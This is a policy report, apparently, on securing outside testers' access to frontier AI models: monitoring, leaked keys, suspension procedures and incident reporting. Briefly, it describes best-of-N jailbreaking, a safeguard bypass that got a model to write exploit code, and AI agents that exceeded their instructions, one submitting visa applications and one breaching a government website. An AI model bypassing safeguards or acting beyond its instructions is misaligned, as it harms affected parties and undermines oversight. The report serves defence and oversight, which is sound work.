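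Many testers would be unaffected, because the practices cover only hacking evaluations that partners run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. A biologist who types questions into a web page, for example, has no test network to secure. But if the rules are expensive to follow, only a few of the companies that run hacking tests might be able to comply. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that the top AI laboratories trust. Because developers shared this supplier, the same fault affected four of them in the summer. If smaller testers drop out, more developers will depend on the companies that remain.

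Developers could help smaller testers by providing a ready-made sandbox. Those testers would then depend on the developer for the environment as well as the model, and might have to reveal their test questions. A public body such as UK AISI could maintain a shared sandbox instead, which would avoid that dependence. But a flaw in it would expose every tester using it, so each would still need to run the checks from inside the sandbox before starting.

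## Monitoring testers' use

Permissions and firewalls can fail without anyone noticing, so a developer also has to watch how testers use its models. Outsiders reportedly had access to Mythos Preview for two weeks before Bloomberg disclosed this, and Anthropic has not said whether its own monitoring had detected them.

### What a developer can record

The developer's server can log the account, time, network address and length of each request and the model requested, as well as the prompt and the model's answer. OpenAI's documentation for API customers distinguishes prompts and answers from "system data" such as account details and usage statistics. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, answers and the results of its automatic filters for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

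| Record | Failure it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Use that continues after the tester's work has ended | A late extension that nobody recorded |
| Time | A shared login, in use around the clock | An automated test running overnight |
| Network origin | A stolen key on an unfamiliar network, or a shared account in two cities at once | Travel, or a test running on rented cloud servers |
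| Volume | Copying by bulk queries, or a public page forwarding strangers' requests | A large evaluation |
| Model requested, including refused requests | Someone guessing the names of secret models | A typing mistake or an old script |
| Prompts | Harmful use, or the wide coverage typical of copying | Red-teaming |
| Outputs | Harmful help that the model actually gave | A tester measuring whether it would |

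Some misuse is obvious from the volume of use, without reading any prompts. If the Sora protesters' page ran on a single token, that token made 217 videos in three hours, about as many as the average artist in the programme made in five weeks. Prompts can also look harmless when the access is unauthorised. The Mythos Preview group reportedly avoided hacking and built simple websites, which a filter for harmful requests would have allowed. Anthropic could have caught the group by checking which model it requested, provided that Anthropic had a record of which models the contractor was supposed to be evaluating.

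A log is most useful alongside a short description of each tester's job that lists the agreed models, dates, networks and expected volume. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected and what they did. They also suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, mainly to save staff time. That person could also check alerts against the test plan, and would often know immediately why, for example, an account's traffic had tripled overnight.

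### Why testers are hard to monitor

Red-teamers send the same prompts as attackers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A tester hired to attack the safeguards may do the same. Automatic account bans would interrupt the test, so OpenAI switched off its banning system for UK AISI in 2025. But anyone who steals an exempt tester's credential also gets the exemption.

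Prompts are therefore least informative for the accounts with the most dangerous access. The developer can partly make up for this by asking testers to declare their subjects in advance. If a team has said it will spend the week on biology and its account asks for help breaking into a bank's network, the developer should call the team.

Evaluators also want to keep their questions out of training data, and OpenAI advises them to prefer private or newly written tasks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data without permission, so a stored prompt should not be used to train the next model. But evaluators can't check that, and engineers who had read the questions could improve a model's performance on them without training on the exact text.

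Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs "without express permission from the evaluators". Because this covers analysis as well as storage, even a filter that reads a prompt and immediately discards it seems to need permission. The clause does not mention account names, times or volumes, and elsewhere the Code requires signatories to restrict account sharing and to have a security team watching for alerts. A signatory can reasonably conclude that it may monitor who is connecting but must ask before it reads inputs or outputs. It should get that permission in the contract, which should name each filter and state what it keeps.

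### Zero data retention and its alternatives

Even when OpenAI agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers, it keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. It can also notify a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for this arrangement, for instance because OpenAI needs to investigate severe misuse. In return for the arrangement, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

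A tester with both zero data retention and a reduced-safeguard version of the model could get dangerous help from it without leaving a transcript. OpenAI has offered each of these to outside assessors. For testers who have both, it makes sense to look for an option between keeping all transcripts and keeping none.

The least intrusive form of monitoring keeps only metadata (times, networks, volumes and model names) and discards the content. Metadata can reveal a shared account or a stolen key. It is weaker evidence of copying, and it is almost no help in detecting harmful use, because harmful and harmless requests can be the same length.

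Alternatively, an automatic filter can check each prompt and answer in real time, and the developer can store only the result. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety filters even for customers with zero data retention. Such a filter assesses each exchange separately, so someone who asks for a harmful program in thirty innocent-looking pieces may never trigger it. A running count of borderline results for each account would catch some of these cases without storing any text, but would also flag most red-teamers.

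The tester can also hold the full logs itself and let the developer's software examine them there. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were introducing versions of this for business customers.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had zero data retention. Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult. OpenAI saw a competitive opportunity and announced in August that it was testing a way to keep offering zero data retention (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers.

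Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains how Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) works. The customer stores the record of its use in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with keys it controls. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this record, so it can connect requests made on different days or from different accounts. It looks for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It flags anything it finds to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the content. Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, though the cloud provider bills for the storage.

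The rolling window addresses the main weakness of filters that judge one exchange at a time. But the arrangement relies on the customer to act. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank has a security team separate from the people using the model, but in a four-person research group, the alert might go to the person who lent out the key.

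OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, is better suited to early access in this respect. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI's staff can then decide, without seeing any prompts, whether to act against an account. A category such as "biological" may reveal a little about an evaluator's test, but the developer usually knows the subject already.

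Anthropic's announcement does not say that EFS applies to testers of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to 30-day retention as of 9 November 2026. They include the Fable models, which are generally available, and the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. While they wait for EFS, some customers can have zero data retention for internal business applications, but only for the Fable models. FIS, a financial technology company that tests models through Project Glasswing, says EFS "expands that work" but does not specify whether EFS will cover Mythos.

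Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* states that covered models are unavailable under zero data retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised it for the organisation. The published terms therefore suggest that partners using Mythos should expect 30-day retention unless they have negotiated something else. They do not make clear whether this also applies to an evaluation firm that receives a snapshot before launch, because the list of covered models contains only models that Anthropic has already launched.

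A developer could still borrow the design for its evaluators, but it should receive the category of each alert, as OpenAI does, and it needs a way to tell whether the tester has altered the logs. Each night the tester's system could compute a fingerprint of the day's log, a short string that changes if anyone edits even a single character, and send it to the developer. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the questions, but the developer could later use it to check that the log was the original. The developer could also compare the number of entries with its own count of requests, in case the tester had left some out.

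### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a programme has 250 accounts, and one tester is sharing hers. Every day the developer runs a check that has a 90 per cent chance of flagging a shared account and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any other. On an average day it produces 0.9 correct alerts and 249 × 0.02 = 4.98 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 4.98) ≈ 15 per cent.

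The check is fairly accurate, but honest accounts outnumber the shared one by 249 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alerts than real ones. If nobody is sharing, the check will still produce about 150 false alerts in 30 days. Staff who have dismissed that many in a row will probably dismiss the next alert too.

The programme could add a second check with the same error rates and investigate only accounts that both checks flag. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching the shared account on a given day falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, while false alarms fall much further, to 249 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about one every ten days. About 89 per cent of alerts would then be real.

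| Rule | Chance of catching the shared account each day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 5.0 | 15% |
| Either of two independent checks | 99% | 9.9 | 9% |
| Both of two independent checks | 81% | 0.1 | 89% |
| Both checks, with overlapping mistakes | 81% | 1.5 | 35% |

In the last row, the second check wrongly flags 30 per cent of the honest accounts that the first has already flagged, instead of 2 per cent. This could easily happen if the checks were for an unfamiliar network and unusual hours, since a tester who flies to a conference in Singapore triggers both. Checks for an unfamiliar network and for requests for a model outside the tester's assignment make a better pair, because travel doesn't change which model a tester needs.

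The lower daily detection rate matters less than it seems, because people who share an account usually do so for more than a day. If the results on different days were independent, the two checks together would miss the account three days running less than 1 per cent of the time. They are not really independent, however, because a tester who passes friends' requests through her own computer during her normal working hours may avoid both checks every day.

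The developer can email a tester after one flag and suspend the account only after two. For reduced-safeguard versions, it can suspend the account after one flag and phone its owner. If ten accounts have that access, a single check produces a false alarm about once every five days, so this would cause little disruption.

These error rates are invented, so a developer needs to measure its own. It can run the check on old logs to count false alarms, then ask a few employees to share test accounts and see how many of the shared accounts the check flags.

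### Decoys and searches for leaked keys

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but belongs to nobody. The developer leaves it where a thief would look, such as a settings file on a vendor's server, and gets an alert if anyone uses it. The key should give access to nothing, or at most to an old public model. Honest testers have no reason to use it, so decoys produce far fewer false alarms than checks on ordinary behaviour.

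Decoy model names could catch people who try to guess the name of a secret model. If a developer adds nine fictitious models whose names follow the same pattern as the real one, someone who tries the possible names in random order has only a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the real model before hitting a decoy. An intruder who already knows the exact name would avoid the decoys. Decoy keys are no use against testers who willingly share their own access, as the Sora artists did.

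Automated searches look for real keys that someone has published by accident. Programmers often put a key in a script or settings file while testing it, then upload the whole folder to a public site. A scanner reads newly published code and looks for strings with the length, randomness or opening characters of a known type of key. Developers can make their keys easier to find by starting them all with the same distinctive characters. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that GitGuardian, which sells this kind of detection, constantly scans GitHub and other code sites and sends automated alerts to the people affected. Such a scan won't find a key posted in a private chat.

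### The xAI key

In 2025, a technical employee of xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. These included an unreleased version of Grok called grok-2.5V and a model that appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX. GitGuardian's scanner detected the key, and GitGuardian says it alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly.

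xAI told GitGuardian to submit the problem through its bug bounty programme. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity does not say whether xAI also disabled the key, which it needed to do, since anyone could have copied the key before then. The date of the first alert comes only from GitGuardian, which benefits commercially from such stories. But Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys had publicised the exposed key before GitGuardian's researchers took it up, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The report gives no evidence that anyone misused the key.

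This was an employee's mistake, not a tester's, but a similar leak soon came from outside the company. Apostol reports in *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs* that on 13 July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, uploaded a script containing an xAI key that gave access to 52 models.

Faster scanning would have made little difference to the first leak. A leaked key stays useful to a thief until someone finds and disables it. If the scanner had needed a full day to find this one, a faster scanner could have cut the exposure from 60 days to 59. Disabling the key within an hour of the alert would have cut it to about one day. The first alert apparently went only to the employee who had made the mistake, and he may have missed it, misunderstood it or been afraid to report it.

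A developer should have alerts about its keys sent to its own security staff as well as to the person who holds the key. Someone on duty, including at weekends, needs the authority to suspend a key before investigating, and a deadline for suspending it. The developer can test this by publishing a working key for a harmless model and timing how long it takes someone to disable it.

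## Withdrawing access and reporting incidents

An intruder may stay connected through an open session after the developer disables a leaked key, and the logs needed to explain the leak may be due for deletion. The developer therefore needs a written, step-by-step procedure that whoever is on duty can follow.

### The procedure

1. Confirm the signal. Compare the alert with the test plan and phone the tester, using a number recorded in advance because an intruder may be reading the tester's email. Allow only a few minutes for this. If nobody answers, or if the account can use a reduced-safeguard version, suspend it first and ask afterwards.

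2. Preserve the logs. Copy them to storage that the suspect account can't change, and stop any automatic deletion. The voluntary practices that American agencies published in October 2026 ask for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs. They concern AI agents that exceed their instructions, but the same records help to trace a stolen key. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile such record-keeping with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident. If a tester has zero data retention, the only transcripts may be on the tester's own machines, so ask the tester to keep them.

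3. Disable the narrowest credential that stops the harm. If one key has leaked by accident, disable that key and let the tester's colleagues carry on. If a tester is sharing access on purpose, disable everything that person holds, or they could simply hand out a second key.

4. End active sessions and tokens. Someone who logged in before the password changed may stay logged in, because many systems issue a token at login and accept it until it expires. IDPro, an association of identity-management specialists, considers real-time revocation ideal and says that organisations without it need to choose token lifetimes carefully. Stop any automated jobs too, and cancel the credential that renews the tokens.

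5. Widen the suspension if the misuse continues or nobody can identify its source. Suspend the tester's whole organisation, and if that fails, the whole programme, as OpenAI did with Sora.

6. Notify those affected. They include the tester whose credential leaked, anyone whose systems the intruder reached, and other testers who have lost access through no fault of their own. A short message within hours is more useful to them than a full account weeks later. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government website.

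7. Investigate. Find out how the intruder got the credential, what they asked the model and whether other accounts show the same pattern.

8. Restore access in stages. Start with a few people whose identity is certain, and give them new credentials and a low usage cap. The October practices recommend replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it, and recording what risk remains.

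None of these steps can recall weights that a tester has already copied. The fourth step is also easy to get wrong. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* reports that, according to NIST, weaknesses in how organisations revoke tokens pose a serious risk to federal systems and cloud services.

### Who can order a suspension

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) notes that a response policy usually states which roles may disconnect or shut down technology. It adds that an organisation's leaders may keep the decision on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. In an early-access programme, the engineer on duty could suspend any single account, the programme's manager could suspend any organisation, and a senior executive could suspend the whole programme. Each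 needs a deputy. If the executive doesn't answer within, say, 15 minutes, the manager should be able to act alone.

Wrongful suspensions can also disrupt evaluations. If an engineer suspended Irregular's account by mistake at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reviewed the decision until 9 a.m. on Monday, the company would lose 63 hours of access. It has at most 72 hours for a typical evaluation. A second person should therefore review each suspension within a few hours, including at weekends.

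Withdrawing access is more complicated when participants use a model through cloud companies. Project Glasswing's members could reach Mythos Preview through four services, so the developer's staff may need another company's help to close an account. NIST recommends that contracts with such providers define who may act on the organisation's behalf, for instance by deactivating a service immediately to contain an incident. A developer should also have an emergency phone number for each provider.

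Some decisions to suspend access are too urgent to wait for a person. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from NIST workshop participants that automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react. Software can safely suspend an account automatically when the signal almost never has an innocent explanation, such as the use of a decoy key. Automatic suspension for ambiguous signals, such as activity at unusual hours, would mostly lock out honest testers.

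Staff need to rehearse the procedure because mistakes in a written plan can go unnoticed until someone tries to use it. CISA investigated an intrusion at a federal agency and found that the agency had never tested its response plan and was not continuously reviewing its security alerts. Google's engineers practise with a role-playing exercise called "Wheel of Misfortune", which often uses scenarios from real incidents, according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*.

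An early-access programme could make its planted-key test harder by starting it on a Friday evening, while the key's owner is on a long flight. The team might discover that the owner's deputy has left the company, or that the key still works 40 minutes after someone disabled it. The team should also rehearse a failure of the login system. NIST suggests keeping a procedure for rebuilding an organisation's main authentication platform. The developer would need this procedure if an intruder controlled the system that revokes everyone's access.

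### How delays add up

If a key leaks and the server limits it to 100 requests an hour, an intruder can send up to 300 requests in three hours, or 33,600 in fourteen days.

The time available to the intruder has three parts: the detection delay before anyone notices the leak, the decision delay before someone disables the key, and the remaining life of any token the intruder already holds. If *r* is the hourly cap, the largest possible number of requests is

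*r* × (detection delay + decision delay + token lifetime).

This assumes that the intruder obtains a final token just before the developer disables the key. On average, a token would be about halfway through its life at that moment, so the last delay would be half as long.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Token lifetime | Total | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours | 300 |
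| Token that lasts a day | 1 hour | 1 hour | 24 hours | 26 hours | 2,600 |
| Alert unread over a weekend | 1 hour | 64 hours | 1 hour | 66 hours | 6,600 |
| Leak unnoticed for nearly two weeks | 334 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 336 hours | 33,600 |

The best improvement depends on which delay is longest. When the response is quick, shortening the token lifetime from a day to an hour cuts the total from 2,600 requests to 300 (88 per cent). If the leak takes 334 hours to detect, the same change cuts the total from 35,900 to 33,600 (about 6 per cent). A developer that has never measured its detection delay could put a lot of work into shortening token lifetimes for little benefit. With xAI's exposed key, the main problem was the decision delay.

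The cap has to cover all the requests that use the key. If the server counts each token separately, an intruder who obtains twenty tokens can send 2,000 requests an hour. The number of requests is also a rough measure of harm, since one good answer from a helpful-only model could do more harm than 33,600 requests for simple websites. For the most dangerous versions, even the quick response in the table may be too slow, so the developer has to rely on preventing the leak.

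### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although nobody had leaked access to either. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Only the Mythos 5 suspension was a withdrawal of early access, because Fable 5 was a commercial product.

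At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes' notice, though its own account says only that the order took effect immediately. The company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

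The letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government does not seem to have published its own evidence. But Anthropic's claim is specific enough that other researchers with access to the report could check it.

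An order based on nationality was a poor way to stop criminals from using the bypass, because the bypass would work just as well for an American. The order makes more sense as a way to keep the model from foreign governments. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That description gives other developers little idea of what they would have to fix to avoid a similar order.

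Reports conflict on whether Glasswing's partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic had disabled its most advanced models, "including Mythos", which could suggest that every version was disabled. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, and Constantin reported that Cisco and Dragos still had the Preview but ENISA had lost it. The Preview probably stayed online for at least some partners. ENISA's loss is harder to explain, since the order, as Anthropic describes it, did not cover the Preview. Anthropic may have removed some foreign organisations as a precaution, or ENISA may already have switched to Mythos 5.

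Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, but only for a set of US organisations that it and Anthropic could identify. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and foreign partners. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 that day, and Anthropic reopened the model worldwide on its own services on 1 July, with the cloud platforms to follow.

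Fable 5 returned with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

During the suspension, American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and foreign defenders for longer. Partners who still had the Preview could continue repairing their software, though with an older model. Fable 5's customers lost it for almost 19 days, and programmers who use it to fix ordinary bugs now face more refusals. Outside researchers who used Fable 5 through ordinary accounts also lost the chance to test the safeguards that had caused the dispute. The benefit to the public is unclear. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work, an attacker could have used one of them during the suspension.

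*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. An early-access programme with 200 organisations and five named users at each would have only 1,000 people to check, which is much easier than checking the hundreds of millions who might use a public product. The developer should limit nationality records to staff who need them, and test whether it can suspend one group without disconnecting the rest.

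Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to judge how serious a bypass is. The scale measures how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. A shared scale could make government action more predictable, but only if officials agree to use it.

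### How the UK institute lost and regained access

UK AISI lost access to some new American models in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded UK AISI from pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

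On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that month that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

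Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior US official's explanation that the government wanted to secure American systems before allies received the models. That could justify a short delay, since a model that finds security holes is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that only if American officials had reviewed Astra first or made an exception. None of these reports connects the request with the incident during the institute's tests in July.

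Washington changed course in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The September request reportedly did not cover Google, which makes Argon, so his announcement is weak evidence that UK AISI has received Mythos 5.1 or the other models it missed.

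UK AISI can't recover the time it lost. If Anthropic and OpenAI followed the request, the public had Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models before the institute could finish testing them, so attackers could already exploit any flaw it found. American testers may have found the same flaws, but a second team often tries different attacks. The institute's 2025 vulnerability reports on OpenAI's safeguards show how much a developer can lose by excluding the institute from testing.

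Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when asked how long the new arrangement would last, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. UK AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so they don't entitle it to a model. It could still ask for written notice and a reason whenever a developer withholds a model, and keep its tests ready to run so that it loses less time if testing starts late.

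### Duties to report

American guidance from 2026 does not make clear whom a developer must tell when it discovers that access to its model has been stolen. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review explains that this excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source". Irregular's test incidents would probably qualify, but the Mythos Preview intrusion would not, because the intruders were telling the model what to do.

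Stolen access fits better under the older category of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Under the October practices, organisations should meet any existing legal duties to report such incidents, including to CISA, but the practices create no new duties. Reports to NIST and the NSA about agents' behaviour are voluntary.

The Mitiga executive makes a related criticism in TechRadar, that the practices recommend monitoring the model, its harness, the computers and the network, but leave out identities and API tokens. His company sells security services, so he has a commercial interest, but the omission matters because identity and token records are the ones that would reveal a borrowed login. The practices do tell organisations to revoke any credentials that an agent has accessed.

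A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has taken a tougher line. President Trump established it on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that developers were responsible for what their products did, partly in response to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says the group was still considering mandatory reporting.

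The group's own statement that month implied that the duty already existed. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the group described notifying the government and repairing the harm as a national security duty that was not optional, and said the administration would not tolerate delay. It did not specify penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was unclear how the government would monitor compliance. The task force's statement is not a law, but a developer that depends on official goodwill to release its models has a strong reason to comply.

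Whether that statement covers leaked access depends on how literally one reads it. RMF24 describes a duty to report any security breach, which would include the theft of a tester's key. But the statement was made in response to agents acting outside their instructions, and Clayton's examples were also of agents doing this. A cautious developer would report a serious leak anyway, particularly of a version with reduced safeguards, because officials are unlikely to accept a narrow reading afterwards.

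In June, Anthropic made a separate promise to the US government to investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the appropriate officials. Using a stolen login for hacking would probably count as misuse, but using one to build simple websites might not. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have reporting laws with their own definitions, so before an incident, a developer's lawyers should check which leaks each law covers and how soon the developer must report them.

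NIST may eventually clarify the American guidance. It plans to update its main incident-response guide to cover AI, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunctions. Stolen access would fit in the first part. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST's workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities.

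Without waiting for these rules, a developer and its testers can extend the tester's contractual duty to report a lost credential so that it also covers unexplained account use and a model acting outside the test. The duty should apply to the developer too, since a leak from its servers could expose a tester's secret questions. The contract should also promise that a tester who promptly reports a mistake won't permanently lose access for that reason alone. Otherwise, someone who accidentally publishes a key has a good reason to delete it quietly and hope nobody copied it.
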